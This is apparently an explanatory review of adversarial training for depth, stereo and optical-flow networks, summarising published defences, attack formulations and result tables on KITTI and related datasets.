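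Monodepth2 probably relies on apparent size as a clue to distance, so the size of the pasted car has to fit its distance. Cheng and colleagues therefore photograph the car from straight behind, with the camera level with the car's centre, and keep the picture's proportions the same as the real car's. They cut the car out with a mask and keep its shadow. For each training example, they randomly choose a distance between 5 and 10 metres, an angle between −30 and 30 degrees, and a pair of street images from KITTI. Their method allows any number of object pictures, but they trained the hardened networks in their main tests on only one, a picture of a black SUV.

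The images look fairly realistic to people. Cheng and colleagues asked 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate them on a scale from 1 (a car projected at random) to 10 (a real stereo photograph). The average scores were 7.7 for size, 7.2 for location, 7.4 for lighting and 7.7 overall.

Because the program chooses the background at random, it sometimes pastes the car over an object that should be in front of the car. Cheng and colleagues used a segmentation network to find and remove such images, then repeated the training. The error under the L0 attack on a tenth of the pixels was 0.248 metres with this filter and 0.251 metres without it, so these mistakes hardly matter.

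Cheng and colleagues also trained a network without the pasted car, attacking the street images directly with the same photometric loss. Its error under that L0 attack was 0.82 metres, compared with 6.08 metres for the original network, so most of the gain came without any simulated object. The further gain from training with the pasted car may overstate its value, because the tests also used pasted cars.

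### Altering the car

The program alters the picture of the car before projecting it into the target view, so the same pattern appears at every distance and angle, as if it were printed and stuck on the car.

Cheng and colleagues use an L0 bound, which limits the number of changed pixels, because it suits printed patterns. Counting changed pixels gives no gradient, since halving the change to one pixel leaves the count the same. They therefore use a smooth substitute for the count. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) devised it in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* to search classifiers for backdoors, which are small patterns that make a classifier assign a chosen label to images that contain them. Earlier searches optimized a pattern and a mask together and tended to spread slight changes over many pixels. In one example on CIFAR10, such a search changed 725 of an image's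 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66 per cent of test images. The new method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83 per cent.

The substitute gives each colour value two adjustable numbers, b_p for an increase and b_n for a decrease. The perturbation δ and its penalty are

$$\delta = p_{max}\big(\mathrm{clip}(b_p,0,1)-\mathrm{clip}(b_n,0,1)\big)$$

$$L_{pixel} = \sum_{h,w}\max_c \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{b_p}{\gamma}+1\Big) + \sum_{h,w}\max_c \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{b_n}{\gamma}+1\Big)$$

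The clip function limits its input to the range from 0 to 1, and p_max is the highest possible pixel value. The sums run over the height and width of the image. For each pixel, max_c takes the largest value among the three colour channels, so a pixel counts once whether one channel changes or all three do. The constant γ controls how gradually the penalty rises.

The function tanh is S-shaped and flattens out at −1 and 1. Each term of the penalty is therefore 0.002 when b/γ is −3, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.998 when it is 3. The terms add up to roughly the number of changed pixels. At the flat ends, moving b further hardly affects the penalty, so an optimizer tends to leave a pixel unchanged or change it as much as possible.

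Separate tanh functions for increases and decreases in each colour value each have a flat end at zero change. A single tanh would not work as well, because its ends would stand for the largest increase and the largest decrease, with "no change" on the steep slope in between, where the optimization rarely settles. Tao and colleagues first used tanh to compute the pixel change as well, but replaced it with the clip function because the tanh version kept adjusting pixels whose change was already close to zero, which slowed the search.

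The attack then solves

$$\min_{b_p,\,b_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_c,\,\alpha,\,\text{street}}\Big[\mathrm{mean}\Big(\frac{1}{D(I_t')^2}\Big)\Big] + L_{pixel} \qquad \text{subject to } L_0(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

where I′_t is the target view with the altered car and D(I′_t) is the depth map that the network estimates from it. In training, ε is 1/10. The first term is the inverse-depth loss introduced earlier, which pushes the estimated depths towards infinity. The attack can't get that far, because Monodepth2 converts its last layer's output into a depth between 0.1 and 100 units, so the reciprocal never falls below 0.01.

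E is the average over random distances, angles and street scenes, a technique called expectation over transformations. A single pattern has to work in all the sampled scenes. It is usually weaker against any one image than a pattern computed for that image alone, but it is closer to a printed pattern, which has to keep working as a car approaches. A 1.8-metre board is 259 pixels wide in the camera image at 5 metres but only 130 at 10 metres, so very fine detail would blur away. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also trained networks against L∞ perturbations of the car, computed with PGD at ε = 0.1.

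### What keeps the clean estimates accurate?

The training loss is the photometric error between the unaltered target view and the view rebuilt with the depth predicted under attack. It has no separate term for clean images. But the error covers the whole image and the attack changes only the pasted car, so most of the remaining pixels provide ordinary training, in which the depth estimate has to match real geometry.

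A network that gave every pixel the same depth would reconstruct most of the street wrongly, so it couldn't reach a low loss. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the published pretrained networks for three passes through the data, at a low learning rate. As a result, Monodepth2's error on unattacked images hardly changes.

### Where the camera position comes from

The projection needs T, the position and orientation of the source camera relative to the target camera. In the general design, a second network takes the two colour street images together as input and estimates T as six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation. Training updates this network and the depth network together, so the method can in principle use neighbouring frames of ordinary video.

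Cheng and colleagues trained on KITTI's stereo pairs, where T is fixed and known from calibration, so their results don't show how well the method works when the camera position has to be estimated.

Video alone can't determine distances in metres, because doubling both the estimated depths and the estimated camera movement leaves the rebuilt image unchanged. The pasted car's distance is in metres, so unless the pose network's estimates happen to be in metres too, the program will paste the car into the source view at a position that doesn't fit the street behind it.

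Cheng and colleagues tested an error of this kind by halving the camera transformation used to paste the car into the source view, which reduced the spacing from 0.54 metres to 0.27. The car at 7 metres would then have a disparity of 27.8 pixels, the correct value for a car at 14 metres, while the street would keep its true disparities. The network trained this way produced a depth map with a blurred outline around the car. Cheng and colleagues show the blur in pictures but give no error figures for it.

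### Two rival training signals

Cheng and colleagues knew of no earlier method for hardening depth networks, so they adapted methods from other tasks into two baselines. Both use the same pasted and altered cars and need no measured depth.

One rival trains on pseudo-labels. The original network, with its weights frozen, estimates depth from the unaltered target view. The network in training estimates depth from the altered view, and the loss is the mean squared difference:

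$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{mean}\Big(\big(D_\theta(I_t') - D_0(I_t)\big)^2\Big)$$

Here D_0 is the original network and D_θ is the one being trained. Because D_0 doesn't change, D_θ can't reduce the loss by giving the same answer everywhere, but it does learn to copy D_0's mistakes. If D_0 puts the car at 7.6 metres instead of 7, the pseudo-label pulls D_θ's estimate towards 7.6. The photometric error pulls it towards 7, because at 7.6 metres the rebuilt car is 4.4 pixels out of place.

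The pseudo-label network was less robust than the photometric one, with an error of 0.94 metres against 0.25 under the L0 attack at ε = 1/10. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the pseudo-labels with measured depth, which lowered the error only to 0.75 metres, so mistakes copied from the pseudo-labels explain little of the gap. According to them, the photometric method does better because it keeps the training procedure that the networks' designers developed.

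How each loss weights pixels may also play a part. If a network overestimates depth by 10 per cent, the squared depth error is 0.49 square metres for a car at 7 metres and 25 square metres for a wall at 50 metres. In the rebuilt image, the same overestimate shifts the car by 5 pixels and the wall by 0.7. If the pseudo-label loss uses depth in metres, it therefore puts more weight on the distant background, while the photometric error puts more on the nearby car that the attacker has altered.

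The other competing method uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar encodings for inputs that mean the same thing. A depth network such as Monodepth2 has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a depth map. Cheng and colleagues randomly change the colours of the clean and altered views, then pass both through the encoder. A small extra network transforms one encoding, and training makes the result as similar as possible to the other. Gradients flow through only one branch.

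This design comes from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels. Unlike many contrastive methods, SimSiam does not need to push the encodings of unrelated images apart. The method here changes only the colours because resizing or rotating an image would change its correct depth map.

Contrastive training makes the encoder less sensitive to the perturbation, but its loss does not measure whether the decoder can still turn the new features into correct distances. The method raised Monodepth2's error on clean images by about a metre, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the absence of the depth task from training.

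The simulation determines the exact depth of every pixel on the board, z_c + s·sin α, so a program could compare the network's estimate directly with that value. This would also work on evenly painted panels, where the photometric error gives almost no signal. Cheng and colleagues do not report a version that makes this comparison.

### Assumptions about the scene

A flat board facing the camera has the same disparity everywhere, but a real car doesn't. If the rear window is a metre farther away than the bumper, its disparity is 48.6 pixels when the bumper's is 55.5. Cheng and colleagues accept small errors of this kind to avoid using a realistic three-dimensional simulator.

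They also leave out glare, reflections and shadows that depend on the scene. The program copies the same colours into both views, so the pasted car meets the photometric error's assumption that a surface looks the same from both cameras. Real paint and glass often violate that assumption. A reflection in a rear window shifts between the two views by a different amount than the window does, so the photometric error would be lower at a wrong depth.

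Occlusion affects pasted and real cars alike. Next to the car, the target view shows a strip of street that the car hides in the source view. If the car is 7 metres away and the street there is 40, this strip is about 46 pixels wide, and no depth estimate can rebuild it correctly. With several source views, Monodepth2 takes the smallest error among them at each pixel, which helps if one of the views shows the hidden point. A single stereo pair has only one source view, so this method can't help there.

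The equations also place the centre of the board on the camera's optical axis, so they describe a car straight ahead whose centre is level with the lens. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their distances and angles cover only common situations. They also don't expect the training to help against ordinary disturbances, such as a drop of water on the lens, because these aren't optimized to fool the network.

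### Attacking the photometric error directly

Later work applied adversarial training to weather, noise and other ordinary disturbances. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation via Stabilized Adversarial Training*, use no pasted car and no chosen direction of error. They train a second network to generate noise that raises the photometric error as much as possible, with a fixed L2 size, and add the noise to the whole image. The training loss has a clean and an attacked part:

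$$L = pe(I_t,\, I_{s\to t}) + pe(I_t,\, \tilde I_{s\to t})$$

Ĩ_{s→t} is the view rebuilt with the depth and camera position that the networks estimate from noisy images. As in Cheng and colleagues' method, the program takes the colours for both rebuilt views from unaltered source images and compares the views with the unaltered target.

Yao and colleagues report that a simple version of this training was unstable and could collapse. They attribute this to the skip connections, which carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder and can also pass on amplified noise. They derive an upper limit on how much a perturbation can change the output, and this limit grows with the number and strength of the skip connections. To stabilize training, they multiply the signal in every skip connection by 0.7. The limit gives a reason to try weakening these connections, but it doesn't prove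 that they cause the collapse.

They also compared the gradients from clean and noisy images on 1,000 KITTI images and found that the two often pointed in opposing directions, so a step that lowered the loss on one raised it on the other. To reduce this conflict, they store noise generators from earlier training epochs and use several of them, instead of always using the newest and most damaging one.

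The full method lowered Monodepth2's mean relative depth error on KITTI-C, a set of corrupted KITTI images, from 0.248 to 0.165. The simple version still lowered it to 0.193, despite the instability. Cheng and colleagues hardened the same network without either remedy. Their attack changed only the pasted car, and they fine-tuned a trained network, which may be why they needed neither.

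## How much robustness did this training give depth networks?

Hardening with the photometric error removed almost all the damage from the kind of attack the network trained against. When Cheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the pixels on a pasted car, Monodepth2's depth estimates moved by an average of 6.08 metres before hardening and 0.25 metres after. On objects absent from training, the hardened network's estimates moved by 0.65 to 1.62 metres. These figures measure how far the attack shifts the network's own estimate, so a network with a small shift can still be wrong about the distance.

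### Six hardened versions of each network

The experiments used Monodepth2 and DepthHints, a variant of Monodepth2 whose training adds depth suggestions from stereo-matching algorithms. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the published weights of each network on KITTI for three epochs, or passes through the data. They paired each of the three training signals (photometric error, pseudo-labels and contrastive learning) with each of two perturbations, the L0 perturbation with ε = 1/10 and L∞ noise from PGD with ε = 0.1. This gave six hardened versions of each network.

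For each attack, they pasted the object into 100 randomly chosen street scenes, 5 to 30 metres from the camera and turned by up to 30 degrees either way. In the main tests, the object was the black SUV from the training images. The attacker had full access to the network. The L0 attacks altered between a twentieth and a third of the object's pixels. These attacks try to make the object look farther away, so the results don't cover attacks meant to make a car brake unnecessarily.

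The averages probably cover only the object's pixels. A car 10 metres away fills about 3 per cent of a KITTI image, so an attack that affected only the car could barely change δ for the whole image. Yet δ for the original Monodepth2 fell to 0.51 when the attacker altered a tenth of the car's pixels.

### Results against L0 attacks

The table gives the mean shift in estimated depth, in metres, for each share of altered pixels. The first four columns of figures are for Monodepth2.

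| Training signal | Perturbation in training | 1/20 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/3 | DepthHints, 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | None | 4.71 | 6.08 | 8.83 | 9.99 | 3.19 |
| Photometric error | L0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Pseudo-labels | L0 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 1.59 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive | L0 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 2.32 | 2.65 | 1.56 |
| Photometric error | L∞ | 0.49 | 0.82 | 2.33 | 4.32 | 0.42 |
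| Pseudo-labels | L∞ | 0.58 | 1.18 | 2.72 | 4.09 | 1.03 |
| Contrastive | L∞ | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 0.60 |

Under attack, the depth estimates of every hardened network moved less than those of its original version. The photometric network trained on L0 perturbations did best at all four attack strengths. Its estimates moved by only 0.52 metres when the attacker altered a third of the pixels, which is more than three times the share altered in training. After hardening, DepthHints and Monodepth2 were nearly equally vulnerable, although the original DepthHints was only about half as vulnerable as the original Monodepth2.

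In the introductions to both papers, Cheng and colleagues compare 0.25 metres for their best photometric network with 1.18 metres for supervised training. The supervised network was trained on L∞ noise, however, so the two networks differ in both perturbation and training signal. With the same L0 perturbations, supervised training scored 0.94 metres using pseudo-labels and 0.75 using measured depth, so the photometric method's advantage is three- to fourfold instead of nearly fivefold.

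Training on measured depth helped more against a stronger attack. With a fifth of the pixels altered, it lowered the shift from 1.59 metres to 0.98, about halfway to the photometric network's 0.34. However, the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth did not improve (0.83, against 0.85 with pseudo-labels). The lidar scans don't contain the pasted car, so unless the program filled in the board's depth, the network would have learned the distance of the street behind it.

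The choice of perturbation mattered about as much as the choice of training signal. When the photometric network was trained on L∞ noise instead of L0 perturbations, attacks on a tenth of the pixels shifted its predictions by 0.82 metres rather than 0.25, and attacks on a third shifted them by 4.32 metres rather than 0.52. L∞ noise with ε = 0.1 changes each pixel value by at most about 25 of 255 steps, while an L0 attack can turn a pixel from black to white, so training on the noise does little to prepare the network for very strong changes to a few pixels.

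Contrastive training instead did better with L∞ noise, for unclear reasons. Its general weakness is easier to explain, because the method borrows its loss from SimSiam, and *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) reports that features from SimSiam encoders were not good enough for high-quality depth estimates.

### How far the estimate moves and how wrong it is

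In the attack tests, ABSE and δ compare the network's depth map with the one it produces for the same scene with an unaltered car. On ordinary KITTI images, they compare it with measured depth. The hardened Monodepth2 can therefore have an ABSE of 0.25 metres under attack and 2.16 metres on clean images.

Suppose a car is 12 metres away. One network estimates 12.5 metres on the clean image and 13.5 under attack, so the attack shifts its estimate by 1 metre and its error under attack is 1.5 metres. Another estimates 18 metres on the clean image and 18.2 under attack. Its shift is only 0.2 metres, which makes it look five times as robust, but its error under attack is 6.2 metres.

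A small shift keeps the error under attack small if the clean estimate is good, because that error can't exceed the clean error plus the shift. If a network's estimate is wrong by 1 metre for the unaltered car and shifts by 0.25 metres under attack, it is then wrong by at most 1.25 metres. Neither paper reports the clean error on the attacked object, so we can't calculate this limit for their networks.

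The problem affects the rankings, because ranking by shift alone can put a network with worse clean estimates first. Among the Monodepth2 versions trained on L∞ noise, the contrastive one had a smaller shift than the pseudo-label one at a tenth of the pixels (0.96 metres against 1.18), but a larger mean error on clean KITTI images (3.22 metres against 2.15).

The photometric networks' clean accuracy on KITTI barely changed, so they did not become stable by giving the same answer everywhere. But clean accuracy can hide a local mistake. If a network misjudged the distance to every car 10 metres away by 5 metres, and each image contained one such car, the average error over the whole image would rise by only about 0.15 metres. Fine-tuning on a single picture of a car could plausibly cause such a mistake.

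In the wrong-geometry experiment, Cheng and colleagues halved the camera spacing for the pasted car, so the shift and the true error could differ widely. For a car at 7 metres, the photometric error was then lowest at an estimate of 14 metres. A network that learned this perfectly would be 7 metres wrong with or without an attack, and its measured shift would be zero. The published depth map doesn't show what distance the network estimated.

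The test would be easy to correct because the program already has the distance at which it pasted the object. It could compare the estimates for the clean and altered cars with that distance and report both errors.

In an independent test, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked the hardened network with their own patches in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*. The patches did less harm to it than to the original Monodepth2, but the hardened network also made considerable errors on cars without a patch. The paper shows these results only in example depth maps and gives no error figures. Some of the errors may come from cars that didn't fit their place in the street, because Zhao and colleagues scaled the cars randomly to between half and full size instead of computing the size from a distance.

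### Objects that were not in training

To test how far the protection extends, Cheng and colleagues pasted in three other cars and a traffic barrier and altered a tenth of their pixels. The hardened networks in this test had trained on L0 perturbations of the black SUV. The table gives the mean shift in metres for Monodepth2.

| Object | Original | Photometric | Pseudo-labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
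| Black SUV (in training) | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| Blue saloon | 4.26 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| White saloon | 4.26 | 1.41 | 2.60 | 2.32 |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 | 1.57 | 1.86 | 2.48 |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.81 |

Adversarial training with the photometric error reduced the average shift on the four new objects from 4.8 metres to 1.3, a 73 per cent reduction, compared with 96 per cent on the SUV used in training. Its advantage over the pseudo-label method also shrank, from a shift about a quarter as large on the SUV to one two-thirds as large on the new objects (1.3 metres against 2.0).

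Similarity in shape doesn't explain which objects were easier to protect. The grey SUV resembles the training car more than the blue saloon does, but its shift was more than twice as large. With one picture per object, it is hard to separate the effects of colour, shape and size.

On the traffic barrier, the photometric network kept only 54 per cent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of its clean estimate, while the contrastive network kept 77 per cent. This may be because contrastive training only teaches the encoder to ignore perturbations, while photometric training also teaches the network what distance to give a particular car. But the contrastive network may also be consistently wrong about the barrier, which the test can't detect because it compares each network only with its own clean estimate.

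The black SUV was new to the network that trained without any pasted car, and that network's estimates on the SUV moved by 0.82 metres at a tenth of the pixels and 0.36 at a twentieth. The first figure is 87 per cent below the original network's shift, a larger reduction than the standard method achieved on average for new objects. Pasting one car into every training image may therefore mostly protect that car. Testing both networks on the other four objects would test this, and training with several different cars could improve transfer.

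### Changes to the training recipe

Most other changes to the training setup made little difference. Keeping the car facing the camera throughout training gave a shift of 0.271 metres, and turning it by up to 40 degrees either way gave 0.249. The distance range, discussed earlier, mattered more.

Combining the training losses helped mainly against strong attacks. When the attack altered a tenth of the pixels, training on the sum of all three losses gave a shift of 0.24 metres, almost the same as training on the photometric error alone. When it altered a third, the sum gave 0.42 metres, compared with 0.52 for the photometric error alone. Adding only the pseudo-labels to the photometric error made the result at a third slightly worse, at 0.57 metres. The pseudo-label and contrastive losses without the photometric error gave 0.85 metres at a tenth and 1.80 at a third, so the photometric error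 accounts for most of the robustness in the combinations.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Monodepth2 from scratch with the altered images for 20 epochs, instead of fine-tuning it for three. The resulting network was more robust, especially against stronger attacks, but less accurate on clean images.

### Another network and indoor scenes

The method also worked on Manydepth, a later network that can use several video frames to estimate depth. Hardening lowered the shift in estimated depth from 1.55 metres to 0.22 when attacks could change a twentieth of the pixels, and from 2.68 to 0.30 when they could change a tenth. L∞ attacks still shifted the hardened network's estimates by more than a metre.

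Cheng and colleagues took the networks trained on street scenes and tested them, without retraining, on indoor scenes from the NYU Depth V2 dataset. They attacked a square at the centre of each image. When the square covered a tenth of the pixels, the depth shift was 3.87 metres for the original Monodepth2, 0.16 for the photometric version, 0.49 for the pseudo-label version and 1.12 for the contrastive one.

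This result suggests that the protection extends beyond cars, since the attacked squares contained ordinary parts of rooms. The photometric network kept 98.5 per cent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of its clean estimate, far more than it did for the traffic barrier in a street. But the missing comparison with the true distance matters most here, because a network that responds weakly to everything in an unfamiliar room would also pass this test. The paper cites earlier work showing that the original networks give usable estimates indoors, but it does not report the hardened networks' accuracy on clean indoor images.

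### Attempts since 2023

The training noise of Yao and colleagues, described earlier, extended the photometric approach to ordinary image corruptions. Other work has found new attacks that a hardened network would have to withstand. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, used gradients to compute patches against four stages of the stereo calculation in nine networks. At every stage, transfer was poor for at least 61 of the 72 pairs of source and target network. A search through about 44,000 patch patterns, without gradients, found patches that transferred better. These patches shared dense gaps, repeated blocks and sharp texture. Cheng and colleagues trained only on perturbations computed with gradients, so a network hardened in the same way would not have been trained on such patterns.

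Several recent defences leave the network's weights unchanged. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces the image to a few colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. *Beyond Classification* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove noise from the input. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines several sets of image features before estimating depth. All three were developed for large pretrained encoders, which take a lot of computation to retrain.

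They also avoid the problem with the reference. *Dithering Defense* and *Beyond Classification* score depth on NYU scenes by root mean square error against measured depth, and the attack in the third paper maximizes the absolute error against it, with ε = 8/255 and ten steps on 648 images. Cheng and colleagues mention a different weakness of these defences. Many input transformations work by hiding the gradient from the attacker, and the network behind them may be as easy to fool as before.

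## How are optical-flow networks trained against attacks?

Adversarial training is simpler in one respect for a flow network than for Monodepth2, because some datasets include the correct motion. The training program can alter two video frames and train the network to predict the known flow. Few researchers have tried this. The most detailed experiment with norm-bounded noise is in the supplement to Schrodi and colleagues' study of patch attacks, and it builds on earlier work by Wong and colleagues on stereo networks.

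### Stereo networks came first

Wong and colleagues fine-tuned three published networks on 160 image pairs from KITTI 2015 and kept another 40 for testing. AANet matches the two images explicitly by correlating their features, and DeepPruner does so by comparing patches. PSMNet only stacks the features of both images, and later layers compare them.

Wong and colleagues trained the networks on a mix of clean pairs and copies altered with FGSM. They computed these copies before training, using the original network's gradients, and kept them fixed for all 150 epochs. The attack therefore did not adapt to the changing weights, unlike in the min-max formula. They repeated the training at ε = 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and also fine-tuned each network on clean images alone as a control. They had first tried blurring the images, a simpler defence, but this raised the error on both altered and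 clean images.

Two tests on the validation pairs followed, one with the old perturbations made for the original network and one with new perturbations made from the fine-tuned network's gradients. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels under FGSM at ε = 0.02.

| Network | ε in training | Old perturbations | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | None (original) | 97.33 | – |
| PSMNet | 0.002 | 27.03 | 23.74 |
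| PSMNet | 0.02 | 2.74 | 13.84 |
| DeepPruner | None (original) | 59.86 | – |
| DeepPruner | 0.002 | 17.99 | 13.01 |
| DeepPruner | 0.02 | 3.33 | 21.39 |

Training at ε = 0.02 almost removed the damage from the old perturbations. PSMNet's error of 2.74 per cent was below the original network's 3.27 per cent on clean images, probably because fine-tuning also adapted it to the reduced image size. New perturbations did five to six times as much damage as the old ones. Wong and colleagues suspect that the networks had overfitted to the intensity pattern of the strong noise. This is plausible, since FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε and the perturbed copies never changed.

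Training at ε = 0.002 also gave considerable protection against noise ten times as strong. For DeepPruner, it worked better against new perturbations than training at ε = 0.02. Wong and colleagues recommend training with small perturbations for this reason, and because it hardly changes accuracy on clean images.

At ε = 0.002, however, the new attack understates the worst-case error of the fine-tuned PSMNet. It reached only 23.74 per cent, but an attacker with full access to the network could reuse the old perturbations, so the worst case is at least 27.03 per cent. A single gradient step from the clean image therefore did not find the worst direction. Wong and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned networks only with FGSM, although I-FGSM had reached 100 per cent error on the original PSMNet with less than half of FGSM's average pixel change.

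### Why a second image does not prevent the attack

A stereo pair, unlike a single photograph, determines the distance to a matte, textured surface that both cameras can see. The network only has to find the same texture in the other image.

Suppose the true disparity of such a surface is 12 pixels, and the texture at a false disparity of 20 pixels differs from the correct one by an average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each value in both images by up to 0.02 can change the difference between two pixels by at most 0.04. The average difference is then at most 0.04 for the true match and at least 0.26 for the false one, so a program that simply compared pixel values would still choose correctly.

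On a blank white wall, every disparity fits equally well. An attacker can draw a faint pattern on the wall in the left image and the same pattern, shifted by 20 pixels, in the right one. The difference between matched pixels is then zero at the false disparity and up to 0.04 at the true one, so the program outputs the false disparity. Wong and colleagues found that weak FGSM noise mostly damaged such regions, including sky, foliage and evenly coloured surfaces, and that white areas needed the least noise.

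The pixel comparison does not explain why iterated attacks also corrupted textured regions. Stereo networks compare image features computed through many layers, and small changes can accumulate across those layers. Vulnerability also depends on the architecture, as AANet withstood FGSM much better than PSMNet, whose error reached 96.98 per cent at ε = 0.02 even when the attacker altered only the left image. Under the iterated attacks, the outlines of cars and people often survived in the disparity map, but their distances were wrong. Wong and colleagues conclude that the network still located the objects by matching but filled in the disparity from what it had learned in training.

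They also use the geometry to explain why adversarial training barely affected clean accuracy. In their view, training only shapes how the network fills gaps, and explicit matching handles the rest. PSMNet is hard to reconcile with this account, because it has no explicit matching and its clean accuracy was also essentially unchanged at ε = 0.002.

A flow network has a larger search area, so it has more chances to make a false match. On images of 256 by 640 pixels, a network that matches features at one-eighth resolution has at most 80 candidates along a row, but 2,560 in the whole frame. Objects also move independently of the camera, so the network can't use a single geometric rule to exclude candidates. With perturbations of at most 0.02, Schrodi and colleagues made flow networks output the motion of a different scene, or a flow field in the shape of the number 42.

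Ranjan and colleagues found that classical flow methods, which match images without a trained network, were robust to their patches. The networks' weakness therefore comes at least partly from their learned components, which training can change.

### Attacking both frames during training

Schrodi and colleagues computed new perturbations throughout training. If I₁ and I₂ are the two frames, u is the measured flow and f_θ is the network, each attack step updates a separate perturbation for each frame:

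$$\eta_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\eta_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{I_i} L\big(f_\theta(I_1+\eta_1,\, I_2+\eta_2),\, u\big),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\Big), \qquad i = 1, 2$$

The attack is I-FGSM with two images as input. Its loss L is the squared error, which did more damage in tests than absolute error or cosine similarity. The program then updates the weights on a batch containing the unaltered frame pair and its attacked version, with the same measured flow as the target for both.

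They trained RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC, their redesign of FlowNetC to resist patch attacks. They hardened four versions of each network, at ε = 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Training lasted 30,000 steps on images reduced to 256 by 640 pixels, with no other augmentation. Each step used one frame pair from a training set of 194, which amounts to about 155 passes through the data, close to Wong and colleagues' 150 epochs.

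The supplement describes the training data as the 194 image pairs of the KITTI 2012 test set. This is probably a slip, because that year's training set has 194 scenes and its test set has 195. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmflow.datasets.kiiti2012* also loads only the training images, because KITTI provides ground truth only for those. The networks were therefore almost certainly trained on static scenes from KITTI 2012 and exposed to moving objects only in the tests, which used KITTI 2015.

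All three networks started from weights trained without KITTI data, so fine-tuning introduced real driving images and attacks at the same time. Schrodi and colleagues describe no control trained only on clean KITTI images, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects as clearly as Wong and colleagues' did.

### What the flow networks gained

Schrodi and colleagues attacked the three fine-tuned networks with new I-FGSM perturbations on the 200 annotated KITTI 2015 pairs. Fine-tuning had made all three more robust, with large gains for PWC-Net and RAFT. Robustness increased with the ε used in training, but so did RAFT's clean EPE, from 5.47 pixels to as much as 10.15. The gains also held against MI-FGSM, a variant of I-FGSM with momentum that was not used in training.

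The supplement plots these results but does not tabulate them. The error axes reach about 40 pixels for RAFT and Robust FlowNetC, and about 120 for PWC-Net. The largest errors probably come from networks trained at ε = 0.002 and attacked at 0.02. For RAFT, 40 pixels would be about seven times the original network's clean EPE, so some adversarially trained versions still failed badly under the strongest attack.

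Training at ε = 0.002 gave no significant protection against attacks at ε = 0.02. This contradicts the result of Wong and colleagues, who found that PSMNet's share of wrong pixels fell from 97 per cent to about 24 per cent after the same change in training strength.

Differences between the attacks may explain the disagreement. Suppose a network's error rises by 1 pixel for every 0.001 of perturbation, reaching 20 pixels at ε = 0.02. Training at ε = 0.002 could flatten only the first part of this slope, which might cut the error at 0.002 from 2 pixels to 0.2 but the error at 0.02 only from 20 to 18.2. An attack that takes one large step gets its direction from the gradient at the clean image, where training has flattened the slope, so the direction may be poor. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient after leaving the flat region, so it follows the steep part of the slope again.

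If this is right, Wong and colleagues' small-ε networks would lose much of their protection against I-FGSM, but nobody appears to have tested this. The two experiments also differ in task, error measure and whether the training perturbations were fixed, and any of these differences could contribute.

The training attack was also crude at the smallest ε, because Schrodi and colleagues used a step size of 0.002 at every strength. At ε = 0.002, the first step already takes each pixel's perturbation to the bound, and later steps can only move it between −0.002, 0 and 0.002. At ε = 0.02, the attack needs ten steps to reach the bound and can change direction on the way, so it approximates the worst case better.

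This protection is useful in practice only if someone could carry out the attack. Wong and colleagues needed about 29 seconds per stereo pair to compute iterated perturbations, far too long to attack a moving car. Schrodi and colleagues also tried universal perturbations, which an attacker could prepare in advance. Even without adversarial training, these did no severe damage to flow networks at small ε, and the error rose sharply only at larger ε. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that flow networks are safe from such noise as long as the attacker cannot access the image stream. If so, training against L∞ noise mainly makes networks less sensitive in general, and the realistic threats are other kinds of attack.

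### Training on random snow

Weather is one of those more realistic threats. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) built an attack from snowflakes, rain streaks, sparks and fog. Their program places thousands of particles in the three-dimensional scene and computes where each appears in both frames, accounting for camera motion and hiding particles behind objects. Because every stage is differentiable, the attacker can use gradient descent to adjust the particles' positions, colours and transparency to push the estimated flow towards zero. People could hardly distinguish the optimised snow from random snow.

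They then retrained RAFT with snow in none, half or all of the "final" training frames from Sintel, an animated film for which the motion is known exactly. The training snow was random, so this was ordinary data augmentation, not adversarial training. The table gives the mean distance, in pixels, between RAFT's flow on clean frames and its flow on frames with weather.

| Snowy training frames | Random snow | Random rain | Random fog | Optimised snow | Optimised rain | Optimised fog |
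|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.19 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.66 | 3.52 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 1.37 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 1.04 |

The random and optimised columns come from different frames, so figures can be compared only within a column. Training with snow in half the frames reduced the effect of optimised snow by 62 per cent, although the network had never trained on optimised snow. It also gave partial protection against rain but none against fog, whose particles are large and faint instead of small and bright. This training did not reduce RAFT's accuracy on clean frames.

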